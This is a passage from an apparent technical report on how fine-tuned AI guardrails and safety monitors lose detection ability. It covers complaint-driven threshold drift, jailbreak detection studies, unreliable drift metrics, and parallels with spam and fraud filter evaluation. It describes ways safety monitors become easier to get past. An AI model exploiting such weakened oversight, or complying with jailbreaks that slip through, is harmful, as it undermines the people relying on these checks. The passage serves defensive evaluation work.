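This kind of damage has been documented for longer in chat models, but studies disagree about its size. In *HyperSafe* (2026), fine-tuning with adapters raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. In *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), training three chat models on a cleaned version of Alpaca caused almost no change. On one benchmark, where a judge scored answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help with harm), the models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 after training.

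Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested two models with two harmless datasets and found that fine-tuning made the model less safe in every combination. Safety fell much less when they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, so most of the damage came from the new content and not from fine-tuning itself. They also repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that set, among other things, the order in which a model sees its examples. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap may come from randomness in how the model generates answers. If guardrails behave similarly, two sites could submit identical feedback and still have different detection rates.

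This makes it plausible that harmless local training can damage a guardrail, but the 85-point drop shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of site feedback.

The protective method that Hossain and colleagues propose adds a penalty to the training objective. Before fine-tuning, they run labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the guardrail and record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. From these they extract the 32 directions that best capture the difference between the two kinds of prompt. During fine-tuning, the penalty is

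λ Σ_j (F_j m_j)²,

where m_j is how far the activations have moved along direction j, F_j gives more weight to directions with strong activity, and λ sets the overall strength. The method raises λ when the penalty and the new training data pull in opposite directions. With this penalty, WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, below the 9.2% of the unmodified model. Protection was uneven, however. In the "physical harm" category, no attacks succeeded against either the original or the ordinarily fine-tuned WildGuard, but 10% succeeded against the protected one. Hossain and colleagues blame the labelled prompts, which included few about physical harm.

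### A guardrail that adapted with little apparent loss

AdaptiveGuard, the system that Yang and colleagues built, gives a more hopeful result. It is a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, which they trained on short safe and unsafe prompts. It updates when it meets a prompt unlike its training data. To measure this, it converts each prompt to a vector f and calculates the distance to the average vector μ of the safe training prompts, and likewise for the unsafe ones:

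d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the training vectors vary in each direction, so a given gap counts for more in a direction where they vary little. The system treats a prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller of its two distances exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts. This caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Earlier training had used 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar input, so jailbreaks weren't entirely new to the system.

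Yang and colleagues then simulated ten types of attack. For each, they started from the same base guardrail, updated an adapter on one jailbreak at a time, and tested the result on 50 held-out examples of that attack. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure, although the hardest attack took 38. AdaptiveGuard's median F1 on 954 familiar prompts changed by no more than 0.4 points during the updates and ended at 85%, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard ended at 80%.

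The familiar set has 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the class to detect, a guardrail that flags everything scores 80.3% (2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314)). When Yang and colleagues updated all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of an adapter, it caught every new jailbreak and its F1 settled at 80.0%, so it may have been flagging nearly everything. They don't specify which version of F1 they used or report the false-positive rate after the updates. The adapter's F1 of 85% is better, but it may be only about five points above what a guardrail would score by flagging every prompt.

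In a separate test, one guardrail learned all ten attacks in a row and caught 100% of each. But each attack was tested right after the guardrail trained on it, so the result doesn't show whether the guardrail still recognized the first attack after learning the tenth.

Differences in setup may explain why the two studies got different results. Both used adapters, so adapters can't explain the difference. Model size probably isn't the whole explanation either, because Yang and colleagues also updated a large Llama Guard without an obvious collapse. The training data differ much more. Hossain and colleagues used 2,000 instructions with written answers and went through them three times, while Yang and colleagues used about 50 jailbreaks per attack, each labelled "unsafe", and went through them once. Training only on examples labelled "unsafe" is more likely to cause false alarms than missed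 attacks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a large increase in false alarms after fine-tuning a guardrail called Prompt Guard 2 on examples of malicious instructions hidden in documents. Between the end of the first pass through the data and the end of the third, its detection rate on one kind of attack rose from 33% to 76%, while its false-positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0 to 47%.

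### Why users' feedback tends to loosen a guardrail

At most sites, though, the feedback will probably contain many labels for wrongly blocked requests and few for missed harmful ones. A customer whose harmless question gets blocked knows about it at once and has a reason to complain. Someone whose harmful request gets through has no reason to report it, and staff may never find out, especially if they review only the items that the guardrail flagged.

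In some designs, this imbalance directly affects the detection threshold. *SafeGPT* (2026) proposes a guardrail for companies that adjusts its detection thresholds when people report false positives and expands what its classifiers cover when people report misses. If few people report misses, the guardrail will adjust its thresholds far more often than it expands its coverage.

A hypothetical site shows how strong the effect could be. It receives 10,000 requests a month, 200 of them harmful. Users dispute half of the false alarms, and staff discover one in 20 misses. Each month, the update rule picks the threshold that would have produced the fewest reported errors. For simplicity, the scores of harmful and harmless items follow bell curves of equal width, and the weights stay fixed.

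| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 3% | 20 | 294 | 148 |
| Fewest errors of any kind | 64% | 0.2% | 73 | 24 | 16 |
| Fewest reported errors | 35% | 0.02% | 129 | 2 | 7 |

The update increases the number of harmful requests that get through from 20 to 129. It still looks like a large improvement by the site's own count, because reported errors fall from 148 to 7.

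One-sided reporting causes only part of this. Even if the site knew about every error, minimizing total errors would cut detection to 64%, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1 and the rule weights both kinds of error equally. Missing reports account for the further fall to 35%. To keep the original threshold, the site would have to weight each reported miss about 190 times as heavily as each reported false alarm, and it receives only about one report of a miss a month. The reporting gap also biases any detection rate that a site calculates from its own feedback, as it does with fraud filters.

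Retraining the weights can do better than moving a threshold, because the guardrail may learn what distinguishes the disputed requests from harmful ones. For example, when Zhang and Ren trained one version of the self-harm detector with logged false alarms as the only harmless examples, detection on the logs still rose from 36% to 96%. But they also kept thousands of self-harm posts in the training set, and a site that trains on complaints alone wouldn't have those posts.

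No one seems to have published a count of what users of real guardrails report, so the evidence that complaints loosen guardrails is indirect. In the closest experiment, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) fine-tuned a guardrail called Qwen3Guard on several mixtures of data. One mixture combined harmful requests with ordinary harmless ones. Another added 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, much like the blocked requests that users complain about. Karne reset each version's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested each version on 24 unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts.

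The untouched guardrail caught 44% of harmful prompts on average, and the version trained without the look-alikes caught 46%. Adding the look-alikes cut that to 33%. On adversarial prompts, detection fell from 68% in the untouched guardrail to 27%. The thresholds all allowed the same rate of false alarms, so the guardrail had become worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and lowering its threshold wouldn't fully fix that. According to Karne, the look-alikes are indirect requests on sensitive subjects, as many jailbreaks are, so the guardrail learned to treat that style as safe. Detection fell less when the training data also included harmful requests in indirect wording. Adding the look-alikes then reduced it from 55% to 44%, about the same as the untouched guardrail.

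Wang and colleagues report a similar spillover in chat models, where training a model to stop refusing harmless requests can also make it refuse fewer harmful ones.

Kim and colleagues tested more balanced feedback with LiSA, the Google system that stores corrections as written rules. Their simulated users reported both kinds of mistakes, and the guardrail's average F1 rose from 82% to 96%. When the researchers reversed 20% of the labels at random, it still reached 92%. Random errors partly cancel out, unlike a steady bias toward "harmless", so this result doesn't show how LiSA would handle one-sided feedback. LiSA also lets the operator require stronger evidence for rules that allow requests than for rules that block them, which could help with that bias.

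Another approach is to search for harmful requests that the guardrail missed. In *Persona Guardrail*, a stronger model judges unlabeled production examples without access to the guardrail's verdicts. Reviewers then check the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. This can find harmful requests that nobody reported, as long as the stronger model doesn't miss them too.

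Deliberately false feedback, which Sangfor's human check is meant to catch, can loosen a guardrail too.

### Why distance is a poor alarm

A vendor can't rely on how far each site variant has moved from the base guardrail to decide which ones to investigate for this damage, even though measuring that distance would need few or no labelled examples. An update's direction matters as well as its size, as the chat model that became less safe in Korean showed. In the one-word-one-weight guardrail, lowering the weight of "kill" by 0.3 lets a threat through, while lowering the weight of "Python" by the same amount leaves the verdict on that threat unchanged.

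Hossain and colleagues measured drift as the distance a prompt's activations moved along the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, √(Σ_j m_j²), averaged over the test prompts. WildGuard had the lowest drift of the three fine-tuned guardrails, at 17.21, but its refusals fell from seven to one. Llama Guard's drift was 45.99, and its refusals rose from one to three. Different models' activations can have different scales, so a drift of 17 in one model may be as serious as a drift of 46 in another.

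Comparing two versions of WildGuard avoids that problem. Ordinary and protected fine-tuning produced nearly the same drift, 17.21 and 17.17. Attacks succeeded 17.1% of the time against the ordinary version and 3.6% against the protected one. An alarm based on drift would have rated both versions equally suspect, even though one had become much weaker and the other much stronger.

Hossain and colleagues recommend two other measures. One, CKA, compares how a model arranges a set of prompts relative to one another before and after training, with 1 meaning no change. The other, the Fisher score, divides the gap between the average harmful and harmless activations by the spread within each group. These measures aren't reliable warning signs either. CKA was 0.83 for both Llama Guard and WildGuard after ordinary fine-tuning, although their refusals moved in opposite directions, and it was 0.86 for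 the protected WildGuard. WildGuard's Fisher score rose from 0.97 to 1.01 while its refusals collapsed and its attack success rate nearly doubled.

To find out whether a site's variant has become worse at detecting harm, a vendor has to run labelled harmful items through it and count how many it flags. If the vendor tests the old and new versions on separate random samples, about 200 harmful items in each sample are enough to reveal a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80% four times out of five.

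## How personalized spam filters were tested

A test like that gives one variant's detection rate on one day, and the next retraining makes it out of date. Developers of spam filters had this problem long before guardrails existed, because a filter that learns from its user soon differs from everyone else's copy. From 2005 to 2007, a public competition dealt with it by testing the learning program instead of any one trained filter. Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo coordinated the competition, which was the spam track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each filter received months of mail in order, learned from feedback as it went, and was scored on every decision.

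### Replaying a mailbox

Every filter had to accept the same few commands, which Cormack and Lynam (2007) describe in *TREC 2007 Spam (and Email) Track Guidelines*:

- `initialize` installs the filter and prepares it for a new mailbox.
- `classify` hands it one message. The filter returns a verdict, either spam or "ham" (mail that isn't spam), and a score that rises with the likelihood of spam.
- `train` gives it the correct label for a message it has already classified.
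- `finalize` uninstalls it and removes its files.

The organizers' software initializes the filter and takes the messages in the order they arrived. For each message, it calls `classify`, records the verdict and score, and then calls `train` with the correct label. The filter therefore classifies each message after training only on earlier ones. The software doesn't depend on how a filter works, so the organizers could test very different learning methods the same way. They also banned network access so that a rerun would give the same result.

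The method grew out of *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, in which Cormack and Lynam replayed the 49,086 messages that one man, "X", received between August 2003 and March 2004. The study made the idealized assumption that X reported every error immediately and correctly.

Few people will publish their mail, and their correspondents would also have to agree. The 2005 track therefore used three private mailboxes and one public collection. A federal investigation had released messages from the energy company Enron, and the public collection combined these with about 50,000 newer spam messages. The organizers altered the spam's headers so that Enron's server appeared to have received it in the same period as the original messages. Developers handed over their filters, and the owners of the private mailboxes ran them and sent back one line per message with an identifier, the filter's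 verdict, the correct label and the score. These lines were enough to calculate every measure, and the text of the mail never left the owners. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) adds that the private mailboxes would stay in escrow so that the organizers could test new filters on them later.

The same learning program could catch most of the spam in one mailbox and miss most of it in another. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* reports that the open-source filter Bogofilter caught 93% of the spam in X's mailbox, 82% in T. M.'s, and 27% in S. B.'s. It flagged about 0.1% or less of the good mail in each. S. B. received only 775 spam messages, compared with 40,048 for X, so the filter had far less spam to learn from there. A vendor that gives every site the same update rule could see similar differences in detection rates between sites.

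Results on the artificial public collection differed from those on the private mailboxes no more than the private mailboxes' results differed from one another, although Cormack and Lynam had expected the public collection to give odd results. This is mildly encouraging for using a common test set, but the private mailboxes differed so much that even an unrepresentative collection could have fallen within their range.

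### Error rates and the area above the curve

The track reported ham misclassification, which is the filter's false-positive rate, and spam misclassification, which is 100% minus its detection rate. In NIST's 2007 results, one Waterloo filter flagged 138 of 25,220 ham messages (0.55%) and missed 882 of 50,199 spam messages (1.76%).

The main summary figure was the area above the ROC curve (1 minus the AUROC), which is the chance that a random spam message gets a lower spam score than a random good message. For the Waterloo filter it was 0.051%, or about one pair in 1,950. Despite this low figure, the filter would have missed 8.7% of the spam if the operator had set its threshold to flag only 0.1% of good mail.

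The organizers also plotted the area against the number of messages processed so far, to show whether a filter was still improving. A snapshot test can't produce this learning curve. Because the curve is cumulative, it rises only gradually if a filter breaks down after 60,000 good decisions. An evaluator who wants to catch a sudden loss of detection should also score each week or month separately.

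For an overall ranking, the organizers merged the results from all the collections and scored them as if they came from one. Cormack, in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, calls the result a "pseudo-corpus", because no filter ever ran on the combined mail. In 2006 it contained 52,989 ham and 110,596 spam messages, going by the overview's table (its text swaps the two totals). The merged figure has the weakness of any pooled AUROC, since it compares one person's spam with another person's good mail. The 2006 results include a complete reversal. These are the areas above the curve for two filters when feedback arrived late:

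| | English public mail | Chinese public mail | X | S. B. | Pseudo-corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSBF-Lua | 0.167% | 0.067% | 0.065% | 0.369% | 0.191% |
| CRM114 | 0.276% | 0.089% | 0.113% | 0.458% | 0.174% |

OSBF-Lua made fewer ranking errors on each of the four collections but scored worse on the pseudo-corpus. A vendor that pooled its sites' scores this way could choose the worse of two update rules.

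### Four kinds of feedback

Real users don't correct a filter after every message, so in 2006 the organizers added a test in which labels arrived after an average delay of 500 to 1,000 messages, depending on the collection. The delay roughly tripled OSBF-Lua's error on the English public mail, from 0.054% to 0.167%.

By 2007, the tests used four feedback regimes (Cormack, *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*, 2007). Immediate feedback gave the correct label after every message. Delayed feedback, in its new form, gave labels for the first 10,000 messages of the public collection and none after that. Partial feedback gave labels only for mail to some recipients, which in the public collection meant 30,388 messages to a single recipient (Cormack and Lynam, notes on the *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, 2007). With active learning, the filter could request labels for up to 1,000 messages it selected.

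The table shows the area above the curve for three filters on the same 75,419 messages. Sculley and Wachman report the results for their Tufts University filter and for the open-source filter SpamProbe in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*. The Waterloo figures come from NIST and the conference proceedings, Voorhees and Buckland's *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference TREC 2007* (2008).

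| Feedback | Labels available | Tufts | Waterloo | SpamProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 75,419 | 0.0103% | 0.0057% | 0.0617% |
| Delayed | 10,000 | 0.0225% | 0.0105% | 0.1373% |
| Partial | 30,388 | 0.0858% | 0.0514% | 0.4870% |
| Active | 1,000 | 0.0144% | 0.0145% | not tested |

The delayed test measures how well a filter performs after it stops learning. Over the three months of the public collection, the error only about doubled. On X's mail from December 2006 to July 2007, where labels stopped after 20,000 of 161,975 messages, the Tufts filter's error was nearly 13 times its error with continuous feedback. Sculley and Wachman attribute the higher error to changes in spam over time, although a filter with fewer labels would do somewhat worse even if spam never changed.

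Active learning with one label for every 75 messages performed nearly as well as full feedback. The Tufts filter requested a label when a message's score fell near the threshold, where the filter was least certain. A guardrail team with few reviewers could do the same. However, its reviewers would never see the most important misses, which are harmful requests that the guardrail confidently scores as harmless.

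### When missing feedback is more than missing data

Some users never report errors. In planning the 2006 track, Cormack considered withholding some labels permanently but decided that this didn't need testing. He argued that a filter always trains on past mail and classifies future mail, so incomplete labels would "simply be equivalent to using a smaller corpus of training data".

That is true if the labelled messages are a random sample of the mail, but not if the chance of getting a label depends on the message, its recipient or the filter's verdict. The 2007 partial test deliberately broke this condition, and the results were much worse than a shortage of labels could explain. The Tufts filter had three times as many labels in the partial test as in the delayed test, but made nearly four times as many ranking errors.

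Sculley and Wachman then scored the recipients separately. For the person whose mail came with labels, the area above the curve was 0.019%, almost the same as the 0.018% the filter achieved when it learned from everyone. For all the other recipients it was 1.75%, about 90 times as high. What the filter learned from one person's mail didn't transfer to other people's. Some of the gap may exist because the other recipients' mail was harder to classify, but Sculley and Wachman don't give the separate figure for those recipients under full feedback that would be needed to check.

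The overall figure of 0.086% reflects little of this failure, even though the other recipients got 60% of the messages. The area above the curve is an average over all pairs of one ham and one spam message. Pairs in which both messages went to the other recipients must have been at most 5% of the total, or they alone would have raised the average above 0.086%. Those recipients must therefore have received very little ham, probably because many of the accounts were disused or were decoys the organizers set up to attract spam.

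Fewer labels can mean more errors even when the 2006 argument holds. Sculley and Wachman gave the Tufts filter 1,000 labels in three ways. The error was 0.014% when the filter chose which messages were labeled, 0.11% when the labels came from the first 1,000 messages, and 2.95% when they came from messages picked at random throughout the collection. In the random case the filter got about one label per 75 messages, so it probably had few labels to learn from for much of the test. The number of labels a site has submitted is therefore a poor measure of how good its guardrail is.

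For guardrails, the most worrying bias is that whether an error gets reported depends on the monitor's verdict, since users will probably report few of the misses. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this bias, and none of the four TREC regimes tested it. The replay loop could easily simulate it by calling `train` after most false alarms and very few misses.

### Wrong labels and differences of taste

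In all four regimes, the filters received labels that the organizers believed to be correct, and producing those labels took a lot of work. X had used the SpamAssassin filter, checked both his inbox and his spam folder regularly, and reported the errors he noticed. His records still listed 421 spam messages as good mail and 8 good messages as spam. If the organizers had treated those records as correct, a perfect filter would have appeared to block 4.5% of his good mail.

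They corrected the records by running several filters over the mailbox and having X rejudge every message on which a filter disagreed with the existing label, repeating this until nothing changed. The procedure saves a great deal of reading, and a guardrail team could use it to label a local test set. However, an error survives if every filter shares it, so a new kind of jailbreak that every guardrail misses would stay labeled harmless in the test set.

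A single wrong label can also distort a very low error rate. Message 23,337 in the 2007 public collection was a German stock tip in capital letters, apparently spam but labeled "ham". The learning curves of all three Tufts filters jumped at that point and later recovered. If a third of the mail up to then was ham, as in the whole collection, one ham message that scores above all the spam adds about 0.013 percentage points to the area above the ROC curve. The filters' total error by this measure was about 0.01%, so the wrong label may have raised the measured error without making the filters any worse.

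Cormack's *TREC 2007 Spam Track*, an interim plan from May 2007, proposed giving filters some false labels to simulate users' mistakes. The organizers didn't include this in the tests they ran, so the track didn't measure how well filters work with unreliable feedback.

People can disagree about whether a message is spam without anyone being mistaken. The track defined spam as unsolicited, unwanted mail, sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient, and whether a message is unwanted depends on the person. The organizers first marked many betting-pool announcements, stock tips and religious mailings in the Enron collection as spam, and later changed them to ham. Researchers call mail that people judge differently "gray mail". *Incremental personalized E-mail spam filter using novel TFDCR feature selection* (Sanghani and Kotecha, 2018) describes a 2008 system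 by Chang, Yih and McCann that added a small model of each user's preferences to a shared filter. The system caught up to 40% more of the spam in gray mail at low false-positive rates.

### Scoring filters across many users

TREC's private tests covered only a few people. *ECML-PKDD Discovery Challenge 2006* (Bickel, 2006) announced a competition on generalizing across users, held at the European machine-learning conference ECML/PKDD. Entrants had labelled mail to learn from, but the organizers scored their filters on separate inboxes for which the entrants had no labels. Scoring each inbox separately avoids the pseudo-corpus problem. *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector* (Pfahringer) describes a successful entry that learned from labelled and unlabelled mail together.

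Bickel and Scheffer (2006), in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*, studied the same situation. Labelled mail from public sources doesn't resemble most people's inboxes, so training has to correct for the difference. The standard correction gives each public message x the weight

p_user(x) / p_public(x),

where the two terms are how common such a message is in the user's inbox and in the public collection. If newsletters make up 20% of an inbox and 5% of the public mail, each public newsletter counts four times. The inbox needs no labels for this. The correction does assume that the same message deserves the same label in both places, which gray mail violates.

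Bickel and Scheffer also compared a single filter for everybody, an independent filter for each person, and a method that gave each new account a shared prior. This prior was a starting assumption learned from other users, which the account's own mail could then modify. The shared prior beat both alternatives. Random-effects models make a similar compromise between treating sites as identical and treating them as unrelated. The result gives guardrail vendors reason to expect that sites with little feedback will do badly if they learn only from their own data.

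The largest test came from Yahoo. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, used 3.2 million messages labelled by 433,167 users, or about seven each. They trained on ten days of mail and tested on the next four. Their filter scores a message x for user u as

x · (w₀ + w_u),

where w₀ holds weights that all users share and w_u holds that user's personal adjustments. With 40 million distinct words, separate weights for every user would require about 16 trillion numbers. Feature hashing avoids this by attaching the user's ID to each word and using a fixed formula to assign the result to one of about 4 million slots. Different words sometimes land in the same slot and interfere with each other, but the errors mostly cancel out.

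Weinberger and colleagues set the threshold so that each filter flagged exactly 1% of the good mail in the test. At that threshold, personalization cut the spam that got through by up to 30% on average, compared with one global filter. They published only relative figures because of a data-sharing agreement, so the detection rate is unknown. A 30% cut in misses would raise the detection rate from 50% to 65%, but from 98% to only 98.6%.

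An average like this could come from a large gain for a few active users and a loss for everyone else. To check, Weinberger and colleagues grouped users by how many training messages each had labelled. The gain was as high as 65% among users who had labelled many messages, and almost 20% among those who had labelled none. They attribute the gain in the second group to the personal weights, which captured individual users' tastes and left the shared weights with a cleaner common definition of spam.

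Guardrail vendors should copy the grouping, because it shows whether improvements at sites that label a lot make detection worse at sites that label little or nothing. They can't count on the 20% improvement, though, because it depended on training the shared and personal weights together. If a vendor freezes its base guardrail and trains an adapter for each site, the sites that label little or nothing don't benefit. The test also couldn't include people who never label mail, because every message in the data had a label from its recipient. Users in the group with no training labels had labelled nothing in the first ten days but something in the next four.

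### Using replay on guardrails

TREC's commands would work for testing a guardrail with little change. `initialize` would load the base guardrail, `classify` would screen a logged request, and `train` would pass a reviewer's label to the site's update rule, including its data filters and acceptance checks. A customer could run the test on its own computers and send the vendor only identifiers, verdicts, labels and scores. The vendor would see how detection changes as the guardrail is updated, which is also the aim of trajectory sandboxes for AI systems. Running the same log with full, late and one-sided feedback would show how much detection depends on the quality of a site's reviews.

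Replaying a safety monitor's updates would be slower than testing spam filters, which had about two seconds per message. If each retraining took 16 to 24 hours, as Sangfor's cycle does, replaying a year of monthly updates would take 8 to 12 days.

Replaying a recorded log also can't show how people would have reacted to a different filter. X would have received nearly the same spam whichever filter he used, because spammers write to huge numbers of people at once. But someone attacking a chatbot sees the refusal, rewords the request and tries again, so a different guardrail variant would have provoked different attempts from those in the log. Replay is therefore better evidence about a site's ordinary traffic than about determined attackers.

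Harmful requests are also likely to be much rarer than spam, which made up two-thirds of the 2007 public collection and 95% of X's mail that year. With the public collection's 50,199 spam messages, the 95% confidence interval for the Waterloo filter's miss rate ran from 1.64% to 1.88%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a guardrail log as long as that collection would contain about 75 harmful requests. A guardrail that flagged 68 of them would have a detection rate of 91%, with a confidence interval from about 82% to 95%. Seventy-five requests would also be far too few to plot a learning curve.

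As a remedy suggested by the Enron collection, an evaluator could insert known harmful requests into a site's log at regular intervals, record the verdicts and never pass the labels to `train`. The inserted requests would have to look like the others in the log. The TREC organizers searched their altered spam for giveaways and found several, including incorrect uses of daylight saving time.

The biggest difference between spam filters and guardrails is who decides the right answer. Whether a message is spam depends partly on what the recipient wants, so a personal filter improves by learning those wishes. A chatbot user's wish for pipe bomb instructions has no bearing on whether the request is harmful. A guardrail trained on users' complaints could learn to allow such requests and still score well against labels from the same users. For the core items that every site's policy forbids, the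 scoring labels have to come from someone other than the people whose feedback trained the guardrail.

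## How fraud filters are assessed when outcomes are missing

When a fraud filter blocks a payment, the payment company doesn't find out whether it was fraud, because the payment never takes place and no cardholder will dispute it. A message blocked by a spam filter still exists, so someone can open the spam folder and check it. If a fraudulent payment gets through, the company finds out only if the cardholder notices it and complains, often weeks later.

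Missing outcomes can outnumber known ones. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model built at eBay. Its training set contained 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments with unknown outcomes.

### Labels that depend on the decision

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and bail is a standard example, because a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases that person. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) attributes the difficulty to judging a new system with data from the decisions it is meant to improve.

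One shortcut is to use only the accepted cases, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls naive. For a payment filter, this leaves out every fraud it blocked, so its measured detection rate is zero. A replacement filter tested on the same payments gets credit only for catching frauds that the old filter missed.

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. Doctors order definitive tests mostly for patients with abnormal screening results, so they rarely discover the cases that screening missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies,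 the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

In payments, labels are missing for the transactions the filter flagged. In medicine they are missing mostly for patients who tested negative, and a guardrail is usually closer to this case because staff review blocked requests and seldom look at the rest.

### Weighting by the chance of a check

The standard correction gives each checked item a weight of 1/π, where π is the chance that an item like it gets checked. The estimated detection rate is then

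(sum of 1/π over checked harmful items that were flagged) ÷ (sum of 1/π over all checked harmful items).

In the biopsy example, π is 75/100 for abnormal scans and 40/400 for normal ones. The 50 confirmed cases with abnormal scans therefore count as about 67, and the 5 with normal scans count as 50. The corrected detection rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction needs two conditions. The first, called "missing at random", is that the decision to check an item depends only on information the evaluator has recorded. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, assume that this decision depends on the test result alone. If doctors also send patients for biopsy because they look ill, the weights are wrong. The second condition is that every item has some chance of being checked, since weighting cannot make up for items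 that have none. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both conditions to give a single estimate. Where the decision-maker may have seen information that is not in the data, it reports a range instead.

Even when both conditions hold, the estimate can be very unstable. Five of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan found disease. If only one had, the corrected detection rate would be 87%, and if none had, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected AUROC was right on average, at about 0.75, but the middle 95% of results ran from 0.58 to 0.86, about as imprecise as in a study of 100 people who all had the definitive test. They found a published study of cervical cancer screening with a corrected detection rate of 100%, which one missed case among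 the women checked would have cut to 70%.

### Detectors fitted to each phone account

Fraud researchers were building detectors for individual customers before the spam competitions began. In the 1990s, criminals copied the identification numbers of mobile phones and made calls that the phone company billed to the owners. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) describes a system that looked for changes in how each account was used. For example, a night-time call from the Bronx is normal for a customer who lives there but suspicious for one who lives in Connecticut.

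Their system learned general signs of fraud from 879 accounts, built monitors from those signs, and kept eleven of the monitors. Each monitor learned an account's usual behavior from 30 fraud-free days, then measured how unusual each later day was. If a customer averaged five minutes a night of the calls a monitor tracked, with a standard deviation of two, a night with 15 minutes scored five. All accounts shared the weights that combined the monitors' scores, and only the stored profiles differed, much as two sites running LiSA share weights but hold different rules.

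The labels came from billing records. Customers disputed charges, and the phone company credited the calls it accepted as fraudulent. These labels had the advantage of not depending on the new detector's verdicts, but they needed a lot of cleaning. The company credited whole blocks of dates at once, so some legitimate calls were labeled as fraud. Fawcett and Provost waited two weeks for late reports. They also found that crediting a call sometimes overwrote other fields in its record, and that their program had learned to treat the overwritten values as strong signs of fraud. A guardrail trained on exported feedback could make the same mistake if the review software alters the requests it handles.

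The system classified 92% of account-days correctly on accounts it hadn't trained on, compared with 90% for a combination of the best hand-built methods and 88% for classifiers trained on everyone's pooled calls. But a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 80%, because fraud occurred on only 20% of the test days. Accuracy of 92% on 5,000 days means 400 errors, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 60%, if every error was a missed fraud, to 100%, if every error was a false alarm.

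The costs of errors help narrow down the detection rate. Fawcett and Provost charged $5 for a false alarm and 40 cents for each minute of missed fraud, so missing all 1,000 fraud days would cost about $18,100, or $18.10 per day. At its cheapest threshold, their detector made about 450 errors costing $5,400. If each missed day cost the average $18.10, about 240 of the errors were misses, and the detection rate was 76%. The missed days probably involved less calling than average, which would make the rate lower.

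They couldn't compare their system with the commercial ones in use, because fraud departments and vendors kept their results secret.

### Investigated alerts and late complaints

Bank investigators get labels quickly by phoning cardholders, but only for payments that a filter flags as suspicious. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied more than 75 million European online payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. For all other payments, the company waits for cardholders to complain, and after a set time it labels the undisputed ones genuine, so unnoticed fraud enters the training data as genuine payments.

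A card company can measure how many of its alerts were right before it can measure its detection rate. In one example, investigators check 100 flagged cards and find 40 of the day's 50 fraudulent ones. The company knows the same day that 40% of its alerts were right, but it can't know that it caught 80% of the fraudulent cards until complaints about the other ten come in.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then averaged their scores. The averaged scores put more real fraud into the daily alerts than a single model trained on both kinds of label. The model trained only on investigated cards was good at picking the riskiest cards but by far the worst at ranking payments in general. A guardrail that learns only from reviewed blocks may have a similar weakness, and a test that uses only reviewed blocks wouldn't reveal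 it.

They also tried to correct the bias in the investigators' labels with inverse weights, but the alerts got worse. They attribute this to the riskiest payments getting the smallest weights, because those payments were the most likely to be checked. In addition, the second condition for weighting was barely met, since a card far down the ranking had almost no chance of being checked. Weighting worked when they instead drew the same number of labels at random from payments over €500.

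Investigating only the highest-scoring claims can also stop a filter from learning about new kinds of fraud. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that investigates only the claims its model rates most suspicious, and found that the model might never learn the true pattern. The model did appear to learn it when the insurer picked claims at random, with probability proportional to predicted risk. Under that rule even a low-scoring claim might be investigated, so the evaluator can also calculate sampling weights.

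### Letting some suspected fraud through

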